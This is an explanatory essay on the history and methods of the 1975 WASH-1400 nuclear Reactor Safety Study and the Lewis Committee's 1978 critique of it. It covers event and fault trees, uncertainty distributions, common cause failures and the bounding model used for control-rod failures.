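# The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis Committee Critique: Judging a Calculated Accident Risk

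## Why the study was made, and what is needed to follow it

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full calculation of how often US commercial nuclear power plants could be expected to have severe accidents and how much harm those accidents would do. Engineers often call it WASH-1400, after its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972. Congress abolished the AEC before the study was finished, and the NRC, a separate regulator that opened in January 1975, published the final version that October. The study's method is now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the accidents that could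 happen, estimate how often to expect each one, and calculate the harm each would do.

### The 1957 report and its update

The AEC wanted such a calculation because it had already published an estimate of an accident's consequences without calculating its probability. In the 1950s Congress was preparing a law to indemnify the public against reactor accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in the AEC's 1957 report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). In the worst case it considered, a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment, the nearly leaktight building around the reactor, failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimated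 toll as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

The AEC could say little about the likelihood of such an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, recounts that the AEC polled experts and settled on about one chance in a million per reactor per year, while conceding that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the NRC, adds that some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought any number would lend credence to the idea that the likelihood could be estimated. Opponents of nuclear power could now cite an official death toll, which the AEC could counter only with expert opinion.

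In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the figures. Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, had warned that the same methods applied to bigger reactors might well give worse results, and they did. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The figures rose mostly because the reactors were larger. A large plant of the early 1970s produced about 3,200 megawatts of heat, more than six times as much as the reactor in WASH-740, and its fuel held correspondingly more radioactive material.

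The AEC then looked for a probability that would put these numbers in context. It hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, which worked from the few years of operating data available and concluded that a reactor would suffer at most one major accident for every 500 years it ran. That was a ceiling, and so short a record could hardly have supported a much lower one. It was no comfort either, since a fleet of 1,000 reactors at that rate would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate mixed engineering judgement, component failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems, and gave between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year of operation. Even at the pessimistic end, Wellock remarks, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. At the other end the wait would be some 700,000 times the age of the universe. (Bartel credits this second estimate to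 the contractor as well; Wellock treats it as a separate effort.)

The AEC's regulatory staff judged both estimates useless. The estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and nobody could tell which was nearer the truth. Bartel reports that the AEC traced the error in the very small numbers to common cause failures, in which several supposedly independent parts fail through one shared cause. Suppose that each of three backup pumps fails once in 100 attempts to start. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If a single wiring fault also disables all three once in 10,000 attempts, they fail together about a hundred times as often. The AEC did not publish the update.

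### From containment to probability

For a while the AEC believed it could license reactors without using probabilities. Its method was deterministic. A designer took a list of credible accidents, called "design-basis accidents", and showed that the plant would survive each of them, with several barriers between the fuel and the public, the last of which was containment.

In 1966, during reviews of proposed reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts recognised that the melting core of a reactor that large might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten mass would sink all the way to China. Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that "reactor safety became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" He said the industry had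 previously counted on containment to protect the public in even the worst accident, but now had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that the chance was tiny.

The AEC's response made the safety argument depend even more on the reliability of equipment that had to start when needed. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, proposed emergency cooling with so many backups that a core melt would no longer be credible. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, objected that this undervalued having different kinds of defence, but an AEC task force backed the industry's solution, and the agency shifted its research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. Estimates of equipment reliability varied enormously. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a reactor's rapid shutdown system failed about once in a thousand demands. General Electric put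 the odds of an accident in which that system failed at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense".

This dispute led the staff to set an informal goal of no more than one chance in a million of a major accident, and no more than a tenth of that for any single type of accident. Confirming from experience that a reactor met this goal would take generations of operation, so the probability had to be calculated.

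### The pressures of 1971–73

By then the tools for assessing risk were better than in 1965. Engineers on the US missile programme had developed fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the component failures that caused it. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had argued in 1969 that experts could win over the public by comparing the risks of nuclear power with those of other technologies. But the study began more for political reasons than because the methods had improved.

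In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised him a new revision of WASH-740 instead. It gave the job to a few regulatory staff with a budget of about $200,000, and they were so busy with licence applications that they made no progress.

Meanwhile, a new environmental law required federal agencies to assess the effects of their decisions. The AEC left the most severe reactor accidents, which it called "Class 9", out of its assessments because it judged their probability to be 10^-8. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was also new, pressed for a better basis than judgement. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling, where opponents accused it of stifling a dissenting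 witness from its own staff. Even members of the Joint Committee, who had long protected the AEC, began to talk of breaking it up.

Hanauer met Rasmussen that March. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision, and Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer went ahead because an estimate of consequences alone would, like WASH-740, leave the risk unquantified.

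The commissioners argued for another year. James Ramey, the most influential of them, remembered the failed 1965 update and did not want anyone to calculate deaths until the probabilities were convincing. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said in January 1973. His position weakened when Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update. The AEC concluded that it would have to release the document, so newspapers would report the estimate of 45,000 deaths whatever Rasmussen did. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of about one chance in a million of a core melt with serious health effects, and a worst case of 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years. Ramey then gave way. Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method" because Rasmussen's team had done little of its fault-tree work by then.

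### Staff, cost and motives

The study's formal charter, dated 4 August 1972, set the goal of reaching "meaningful conclusions about the risks of nuclear accidents using current technology" and allowed for some imprecise results. Rasmussen directed the work part-time as a consultant, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it from day to day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the project took three years, 60 people plus consultants, 70 person-years and about $4 million. About ten of the staff were AEC employees. The others came from national laboratories, universities and private firms, including Boeing, which supplied fault-tree analysts. The team issued a draft in August 1974, received about 90 letters of comment, and revised the report for publication in October 1975.

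The people behind the study wanted different things from it. R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, hoped it would end the attention paid to WASH-740. Ramey added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which grew into the report's much-criticised summary. Levine wanted a practical tool that regulators could use to settle disputes, such as the one over shutdown failures, and to improve the staff's competence.

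It is fair to ask how far these hopes shaped the result. The published report describes the team as independent, with no direction from the AEC beyond its charter. That is hard to reconcile with Wellock's account, in which Ramey micromanaged parts of the study and its staff assignments. Rasmussen also told Congress in September 1973, a year before the draft appeared, that he expected his findings to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. But the draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the long-accepted figure of one in a million. It traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common cause failures, which regulators had tended to neglect. A team set on telling its sponsors what they expected to hear would not have reported those findings. The same argument does not apply to the low death tolls, which were what the AEC had hoped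 for.

### Cooling and shutting down a reactor

A power reactor boils water to drive a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. The core holds about 100 tons of uranium in thin metal rods about 12 feet long, inside a large steel vessel full of water. The water carries off the heat and slows the neutrons that pass from one splitting atom to the next. Without the water, the chain reaction stops. Operators or automatic circuits can also stop it by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. Rapid insertion is called a scram.

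After the chain reaction stops, the fuel continues to produce heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of the reactor's previous power, or some 220 megawatts in a large plant. It falls quickly at first and then slowly. If nothing removes it, the water boils away and the fuel heats towards its melting point of about 5,000°F (2,800°C). The result is a core melt. The whole risk calculation centers on core melts because only they could release very large amounts of radioactivity.

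US utilities used two types of reactor, both cooled by ordinary water. In a pressurised-water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. This hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A PWR typically has a large containment building with room for escaping steam to expand, while a BWR has a smaller containment and a pool of water that condenses the steam. Rasmussen's team analysed one plant of each type, the Surry 1 PWR in Virginia and the Peach Bottom 2 BWR in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to 100 reactors.

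The study distinguished two routes to a core melt. A loss-of-coolant accident starts with a break in the cooling system, from a half-inch hole to a severed pipe three feet across. The water is under such pressure that much of it flashes to steam and blows out through the break. Losing the water ends the chain reaction, but decay heat will still melt the fuel unless the emergency core cooling system, a separate set of pumps, pipes and tanks, delivers more water soon enough. The other route starts with a transient, which is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of power from the grid. Transients are routine, and plants are designed to handle them. A transient leads to a melt only if the shutdown (scram) fails or if every system for removing decay heat fails afterwards.

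### Frequencies and the log-normal distribution

Analysts state accident frequencies per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. If the frequency of a core melt is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, a plant has a one-in-20,000 chance of a core melt in each year it operates, including the first. With 100 such plants, the chance of a core melt at one of them in a given year is about one in 200.

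Operating experience was too limited to establish a core-melt rate as low as one in 20,000 per reactor-year. When Rasmussen's team wrote, US commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one in 67 per reactor-year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time. The record was therefore consistent with a rate some 300 times higher than one in 20,000, and any lower estimate had to come from calculation.

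The inputs to the calculation were uncertain, and WASH-1400 described most of them with log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits failure rates because they cannot fall below zero and engineers tend to know them only to within some factor. For example, a valve might fail once in 1,000 demands, give or take a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, three times the central value and a third of it are equally far from the middle.

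Two formulas do most of the work. Let *k* be the ratio of the 95th percentile, the value with only a 5% chance of being exceeded, to the median, the value with half the probability on each side. On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(*k*) / 1.645

and the mean follows from it:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

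The mean always exceeds the median, because the long upper tail pulls the mean up. With a median of one in 20,000 and a *k* of 5, σ is 0.98 and the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about one in 12,400. With the same median and a *k* of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about one in 7,500. Widening the stated uncertainty therefore raises the mean risk even when the median stays the same. The study reported medians. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that some readers mistook these for means and so thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did.

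The final report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its probabilities an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction, a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. It added that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. Three years later, a seven-member group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the work for the NRC and found the method sound but the factor of 5 too small. The group could not say how much too small, nor whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". He thought that Rasmussen agreed.

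## How the study calculated the chance of a core melt

Rasmussen's team first planned to do the whole calculation with fault trees, but soon found that these were not enough. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its causes, which suits a question such as how often a set of pumps will fail to start. It is a poor way to find the possible accidents, because a reactor's safety systems depend on one another and the outcome depends on which of them work. The team therefore added event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees used in business planning. An event tree starts from one mishap and traces what could happen next.

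### Earlier attempts

Engineers had tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster long before 1972. General Electric ran the government's plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and in 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events". Each link would be a small malfunction or mistake with its own probability, and the company would combine these probabilities. Bartel recounts that within eight months General Electric realised it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and their failure records did not suit the statistics. The statisticians and reactor engineers also did not know each other's fields. The company kept working on the reliability of individual components, but in 1964 its staff admitted that the larger model had failed.

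Fault trees solved part of this problem. John Garrick, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a fairly sophisticated one for a reactor. With such a tree and enough data, an engineer could estimate how often a particular system would fail. But NASA, which had also taken up fault trees in the 1960s, was backing away from them because the estimates it got from them were so uncertain. Opponents of nuclear power used this in their arguments.

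Engineers still lacked a systematic way to get from the failure of single systems to a list of whole accidents and their frequencies. The study used event trees to list the accidents and fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail. Each branch of an event tree also specifies what has already gone wrong by the time a system has to work, so the analyst can calculate that system's chance of failure under those conditions instead of using the same figure for every accident.

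### Drawing the trees

The team first chose the initiating events, the mishaps that start accidents. It began by locating the radioactivity in the plant. Nearly all of it is in the core, and the next largest amount, far smaller, is in the storage pool for used fuel. The team therefore limited the list to events that might melt the core: breaks in the cooling system (sorted by size), rupture of the reactor vessel, and transients. When a rare transient and a common one led to the same result, the team dropped the rare one because it added almost nothing to the total.

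The next step was to draw an event tree for each important initiating event. The Main Report published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this with a large pipe break. The outcome then depends, in order, on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency core cooling works, whether the systems that wash radioactivity out of the containment air work, and whether the containment holds. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths, but many of these are impossible. Without power none of the other systems can run, so eight paths reduce to one. If the emergency cooling fails, the core melts and eventually breaches the containment, so there are no paths in which the cooling fails and the containment holds. Removing the impossible paths leaves seven.

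The frequency of each path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the way. Safety systems usually work, so the analyst treats the probability of each success as 1. The team put the frequency of a large pipe break at one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of such a break followed by failure of the emergency cooling at about one in 500,000 per reactor-year. This implies that the cooling would fail in about one in 50 such breaks. Part of that figure reflects a connection between the two events, because a fragment from the flywheel of a main coolant pump might disable the emergency cooling after a break in certain pipes.

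The study usually calculated the probability of each system failure with a fault tree. In the Main Report's example, the top failure is the loss of electric power to the safety systems. These need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch on the alternating current. Losing either current counts as a loss of power, so the two causes meet at an "or" gate and their probabilities add. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, power fails about twice in 1,000. One level down, the alternating current can come from either the grid or the plant's own diesel generators. It is lost only if both fail, so they meet at an "and" gate, where probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. If the grid and the diesels each failed three times in 100, both would fail together about once in 1,000. The analyst keeps dividing causes in this way until the tree ends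 in events with known failure rates, such as a valve sticking or an operator leaving a switch in the wrong position.

A transient at Surry shows how the two kinds of tree worked together. When the reactor shuts down, auxiliary feedwater pumps can remove decay heat by sending water to the steam generators. With power from the grid, the fault tree gave these pumps a failure probability of 4 × 10^-5 per demand. If the initiating event was the loss of the grid, the figure rose to 1.5 × 10^-4. The electric pumps then depended on diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of the diesels, which could serve only one of them at a time. Experience suggested that a plant would lose the grid about once in five years, and that one time in five the power would not return within about an hour, soon enough to restart the normal cooling. The frequency of a core melt by this route was therefore

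0.2 × (1.5 × 10^-4) × 0.2 = 6 × 10^-6 per reactor-year

or about one in 170,000. A single fault tree for the feedwater pumps, drawn without reference to how the accident began, would have missed the nearly fourfold difference.

The team acknowledged that the method had limits. Each branch allows only success or failure, so the team counted doubtful cases as failures and treated any melting as a complete melt. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that yes-or-no branches are an imperfect model, because valves sometimes only leak and fires vary in size. Two analysts are also likely to draw different trees for the same system, and nobody can prove that a tree includes every important path to failure.

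### Failure rates and expert judgment

US reactors had not run long enough to supply failure rates for most of their parts, so the team also used records from fossil-fuelled power stations, chemical plants and other industries. It reasoned that a pump or valve in a reactor mostly works under similar conditions. But a serious accident would expose equipment to radiation and very hot steam, so the team asked reliability specialists how much worse the parts would perform, and raised the failure rates and their uncertainties accordingly. It also checked some components against their design requirements and adjusted the rates where it found deficiencies.

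The failure rates covered human causes as well as hardware faults. For example, an operator may miss a step, or a technician may disable a pump for testing. In many of the fault trees, these human causes contributed more to a system's failure than broken equipment did.

Most of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in each direction, and a few by a factor of 30. To combine them, the team used a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each rate from its distribution and recalculates the result. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty for the whole system. The team argued that a risk assessment could tolerate much larger errors than ordinary reliability engineering, which often aims to choose between two similar designs. It also reported that its estimates for whole systems closely matched measured values where these existed. This agreement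 is useful support, but the team could check only systems that had failed often enough for their failure rates to be measured.

The team used expert judgment where records were lacking. This produced subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Critics asked whether a calculation based on opinions could be valid. Lewis and colleagues answered that subjective probabilities were necessary and appropriate, and that without them the team could have reached no quantitative conclusions. They gave the example of horse racing, where the starting odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet the results over many races agree remarkably well with those odds.

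The group attached conditions to this defence. Analysts had to label subjective probabilities clearly and say how far they could be trusted, and the people supplying them needed experience of the kind of event in question. It also mattered that Rasmussen's team had used the trees to combine expert judgments about individual steps with the data, rather than simply guessing the probability of a core melt.

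The comparison with racing fits some steps better than others. Bettors see the result within minutes and can adjust before the next race. An engineer who has worked with pumps for years has had some similar feedback, but nobody had any on how often a large reactor vessel bursts. The group named vessel failure as a case that called for extra caution. The study team had estimated its chance at one in 10 million per year and found that it would have to be at least 100 times more likely to contribute noticeably to core melts at Surry. The estimate could therefore be far too low without much effect on the result, but with no experience to go on, a hundredfold error is hard to rule out.

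The trees produced about 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt. To reduce the work, the team first analysed many of them with simple, pessimistic assumptions. If a sequence still looked negligible beside others that released similar amounts of radioactivity, the team could set it aside. The team then reanalysed the important sequences in more detail, often several times, and added up their frequencies. This kind of screening is safe only if the assumptions are pessimistic enough, and it cannot account for sequences that nobody has thought of.

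### The check valves at Surry

One accident sequence the method found at Surry involved the low-pressure injection system, part of the emergency core cooling. Its pipes were built to withstand 600 pounds per square inch, but they connected to the reactor's main cooling system, which ran at 2,250. Only two check valves in a row, which let water flow towards the reactor but not back, kept the high pressure out of the weaker pipes.

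If both valves failed, the low-pressure piping would almost certainly burst. The reactor would lose water as if through a six-inch hole, and the same break would disable the injection system needed to replace that water. The break would also be in a neighbouring building outside the containment, so radioactivity from the melting core would have a direct path to the open air. Engineers came to call this accident Event V, after its label in the study.

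Two good valves seldom fail together, but one could stick open unnoticed because the other would still hold back the pressure. The plant would then run normally, perhaps for years, with only one valve protecting it. The team calculated the frequency of the accident as 4 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, or one in 250,000 reactor-years.

Rubin, in *The Probability of Intersystem LOCA*, a later study by the NRC's staff, set out the arithmetic using the failure rates from WASH-1400. (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident.) A valve can fail to close properly after use and leak heavily, at a rate *L* of 2.6 × 10^-3 per year, or its disc can rupture, at a rate *R* of 8.8 × 10^-5 per year. If two valves fail independently at rates *a* and *b*, the chance that the first fails and the second then fails, all within *t* years, is approximately

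*a* × *b* × *t*² / 2

The division by two is there because the valves can fail in either order and this formula counts only one of them.

Rubin left out the case in which both valves leak, because operators would discover it when they brought the reactor up to pressure. That leaves a leak in one valve followed by a rupture in the other, which can happen in two ways, and the rupture of both, which can also happen in two ways. Adding these and dividing by the number of years *T* between tests gives the average frequency:

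(*L* × *R* + *R*²) × *T* = 2.4 × 10^-7 × *T* per reactor-year

With no test in a 40-year life, the average for one pair of valves is 9.5 × 10^-6. With a test every year, it is 2.4 × 10^-7, a fortieth as much. The study averaged over the first five years, for which the formula gives 1.2 × 10^-6 per pair. A plant with three such pairs would total 3.5 × 10^-6, close to the 4 × 10^-6 in WASH-1400.

According to the formula, the risk grows with the time since anyone last checked the valves, so regular leak tests reduce it without any new safety system. The team estimated that testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

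Adding equipment could increase the risk. Rubin considered a pipe with two check valves and a third, motor-driven valve that was normally closed. The closed valve would hide a leak through both check valves when the reactor started up, and the rules at the time required operators to open the motor-driven valve periodically to show that it worked. Without leak tests, this arrangement had an estimated accident frequency of 2.8 × 10^-4, about 30 times that of two check valves alone.

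The fix took longer than the Lewis group's report suggests. The group wrote in 1978 that the problem had "already been addressed" in the reactors concerned. But in February 1980 the NRC told every operator of a water-cooled reactor that it had no information that they were testing or monitoring these valves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *LWR Primary Coolant System Pressure Isolation Valves (Generic Letter 80-14)* (1980) called for tests or continuous surveillance as soon as possible and demanded a description of each plant's valves within 20 days. Operators could monitor the pressure behind each valve, check the valve for leaks, or inspect it with ultrasound or X-rays, at every shutdown and whenever it had moved. The NRC had already been raising the matter in plant-by-plant reviews, but more than four years had passed since the final report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue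 105*, a later account of the problem, records that the agency later required leak tests of check valves that isolate low-pressure systems outside the containment, although it at first exempted most boiling-water reactors.

### The results for Surry and Peach Bottom

The team analysed the two plants separately and found different weaknesses in each. The table gives the main contributors in core melts per million reactor-years. In this unit, the old assumption of one in a million is 1. The figures come from the medians in the Main Report.

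| Plant and accident | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| **Surry (pressurised-water reactor)** | |
| Small break, ½ to 2 inches across | 20 |
| Transient followed by loss of decay heat removal | 9 |
| Break of 2 to 6 inches | 6 |
| Failure of the check valves | 4 |
| Large break, over 6 inches | 3 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 |
| **Peach Bottom (boiling-water reactor)** | |
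| Transient followed by loss of decay heat removal | 20 |
| Transient followed by failure to scram | 10 |
| Pipe breaks | Under 1 for each size of release |

Breaks of less than six inches account for more than half of the Surry total. A small break is about ten times as likely as a large one, and the high-pressure pumps needed for small breaks were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps needed for large ones. Human error was the weak point in many of these sequences. The emergency system first pumps water from a storage tank, and operators must later realign it to recirculate the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. After a large break, the chance that recirculation would fail depended largely on human error.

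At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks added little to the chance of a core melt because the combined emergency cooling systems were more reliable. Transients dominated because they are so common. A reactor shuts down about ten times a year, and its decay heat must be removed each time. The team put the chance of failing to remove it at 1.6 in a million per shutdown. With ten shutdowns a year, that comes to 16 core melts per million reactor-years, or about 20 after rounding. The same multiplication applies to the chance that the control rods fail to stop the reaction, which the team put at 1.2 in a million. That figure depended heavily on how the team treated common cause failures.

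The entries in the table add up to about 42 for Surry and 30 for Peach Bottom. Surry's final total was higher, at somewhat more than 50. One reason is that the median of a sum of skewed quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. Another is smoothing. The team had sorted the accidents into categories by the size of the release, and to allow for sorting errors it added to each category a tenth of the probability in the neighbouring ones. This raised one category at Surry from under 1 per million to 6. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", though they noted that its effect was not large and that it raised the estimated risk.

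The average for the two types of plant was about 50 core melts per million reactor-years, or one in 20,000, the study's headline figure. Even the study's lower bound, 10 per million, was ten times what experts had assumed.

The breakdown helps to explain why they were so far off. Safety reviews had concentrated on a list of severe design-basis accidents, especially the large pipe break. For that accident the old assumption was not absurd, since the team's own estimate for Surry was 3 per million. Most of the remaining chance of a melt came from smaller and more ordinary events. A small leak or a loss of grid power happens far more often than a large pipe break, and it still leads to a melt if the backup systems fail. With ten shutdowns a year, keeping the chance of a core melt to one in a million per year would require decay heat removal to fail no more than once in 10 million shutdowns.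 No equipment with human operators had shown anything close to that reliability.

### How far to trust the ranking and the numbers

The Lewis group is best remembered for criticizing the study, but it also approved of much of it. It called WASH-1400 a "conscientious and honest effort" and a substantial advance over earlier work. In the group's view, Rasmussen's team had made the study of reactor safety more rational, traced the ways many accidents could develop, and shown how to estimate the risk of those for which data existed. The group also credited the team with the first systematic calculation of harms other than early deaths, such as delayed cancers and contaminated land. Despite its faults, WASH-1400 was the most complete single account of reactor accident probabilities.

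A real plant has perhaps billions of possible chains of events, and every form of analysis picks out a manageable number that matter. Event trees do this by working forwards and fault trees by working backwards. The Lewis Committee wrote that it was incorrect to call the combination fundamentally flawed, because it is "just an implementation of logic". The difficulties in applying it were whether the data were good enough, whether the model resembled the plant, and how the analysts handled the statistics. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit already set by experience.

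The group had more confidence in the relative probabilities of different accidents than in the absolute ones. This is reasonable because if the failure rates for pumps are all three times too low, the calculated probability of every sequence that depends on one pump failure is also three times too low, but the order of those sequences stays the same. Rubin took this view of the check valves, warning that the absolute frequencies had large error bands but that comparing testing schedules still gave useful guidance.

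The ranking can still be wrong, though. Some mistakes affect one accident and not another, and any accident missing from the trees is also missing from the ranking. The uncertainties can also be wide enough to leave the order unclear. The team gave its estimate for small breaks at Surry an error factor of about 3, for a range of roughly 7 to 60 per million. Its estimate for the check valves had an error factor of 10, for a range of 0.4 to 40 per million. Small breaks are probably the more frequent cause of core melts, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

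The ranking of accident causes also depends on whether the aim is to prevent core melts or to protect people living near the plant. Lewis and colleagues described the check valves as the main contributor to the probability of a core melt in the pressurised-water plant. By the study's medians, the valves contributed only about a tenth of that probability, well behind small breaks. They did dominate the probability of large releases, because an accident caused by their failure bypassed the containment. Most melts after a small break would instead sink into the ground beneath the plant and release much less.

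The group complained that the NRC had made too little use of such findings. Three years after the final report, it said, neither the agency's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance of transients, small breaks and human error. All three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island six months later. The group recommended that the NRC use event trees and fault trees to set research priorities, direct its inspectors, review existing rules and evaluate new designs. It advised against using them to determine absolute probabilities, even for a single system, unless the data were adequate and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. Where the data were poor, the trees could still show how an accident might unfold. Analysts should in that case state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to produce a number.

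## Failures with a shared cause: the control-rod calculation

At an "and" gate in a fault tree, the analyst multiplies probabilities. The rule that always holds for two failures A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the chance of B once A has happened. The analyst may replace it with the plain chance of B only if the two are independent, meaning that learning of A would not change the odds on B. Within one safety system that is often false. If a pump fails because a technician reassembled it wrongly, the pump beside it, which the same technician serviced, is now more likely to fail too.

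When safeguards do fail independently, having backups makes an accident unlikely and also gives engineers plenty of warning. Lewis and colleagues showed this with an example of three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands, so that all three fail together with probability 10^-6 per demand. After about 10,000 demands, the chance that the accident has happened is still only 1%, but each safeguard has failed about 100 times, and any given pair has probably failed together once. The staff can measure these failure rates and fix whatever keeps going wrong.

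A shared cause takes away both advantages. As with the three backup pumps and their wiring fault, a defect that disables all three safeguards once in 10,000 demands raises the chance of total failure from 10^-6 to about 10^-4. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same defect cuts the independent part from 10^-6 to 10^-8 but leaves the total near 10^-4. There may also be no warning, because the first failure from this cause is the accident itself. Even a defect that disabled all three once in a million demands would double the original figure, and no plant keeps records long enough to rule out such a defect.

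Fault trees can include some shared causes of failure. Surry's two reactors shared a diesel generator, which the analysts could see on the plant's drawings and include in the tree. But drawings do not show that a set of relays came from the same faulty batch. Rasmussen's team needed another method for hidden dependence like this, and the one it chose drew more criticism than any other part of its statistics.

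### Three control rods

In its work on scram failures in boiling-water reactors, the team calculated the chance that three particular adjacent control rods would all fail to go in. Based on experience, the chance for a single rod was about 10^-4. The chance for all three depended on how often rods fail together, which was much harder to establish.

The team used what it called the "square-root bounding model". In principle, an analyst could list every possible model *M* of how the rods fail, calculate the failure probability P(*M*) under each, and judge the probability Q(*M*) that each model is the right one. The answer is then the weighted average:

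P = Σ P(*M*) × Q(*M*)

The Lewis group had no objection to this, provided that the list was complete and the models did not overlap. Since nobody can write out such a list, the team used only two models, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. It assumed that Q was log-normal and that the bounds lay at equal distances from its middle. It then took the middle as its answer, which is the geometric mean of the two bounds:

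P = √(P_lower × P_upper)

For the lower bound, the team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives (10^-4)³ = 10^-12. For the upper bound, it assumed that in 1% of the cases in which one rod fails, all three do, which gives 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6. The geometric mean is 10^-9.

The team claimed some experimental basis for the 1%, but it had none for choosing the midpoint. The group wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". It pointed out that with a normal distribution in place of the log-normal, the answer would have been the ordinary average of the two bounds, 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times higher. (The group rounded this to 10^-6.)

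The geometric mean does not follow from the log-normal assumption either. The weighted average is a mean, whereas the midpoint of a log-normal is its median. Suppose the two bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles. The upper bound is then 1,000 times the median, so

σ = ln(1,000) / 1.645 = 4.2

mean = 10^-9 × exp(4.2² / 2) ≈ 7 × 10^-6

This mean is about seven times the upper bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% of the distribution above that bound, and almost a quarter comes from values greater than 1, which are impossible for a probability. A log-normal this wide does not sensibly describe anyone's belief about control rods.

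| Treatment of the same two bounds | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, as in the study | 1 × 10^-9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Mean of a log-normal with the bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles | 7 × 10^-6 |

The highest answer is about 7,000 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

The main problem is the lower bound. A lower bound is informative if there is reason to think the true value might be close to it. The figure of 10^-12 came from assuming that rods never fail from a shared cause, although the calculation was meant to estimate how often they do. The group called it absurdly low, yet the geometric mean gives it as much influence as the upper bound. If the lower bound were 100 times higher, the study's answer would rise tenfold, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. If the team had considered four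 rods instead of three, assuming independence would have given a lower bound of 10^-16 and the geometric mean would have dropped to 10^-11, even though a defect common to all the rods would have been just as likely.

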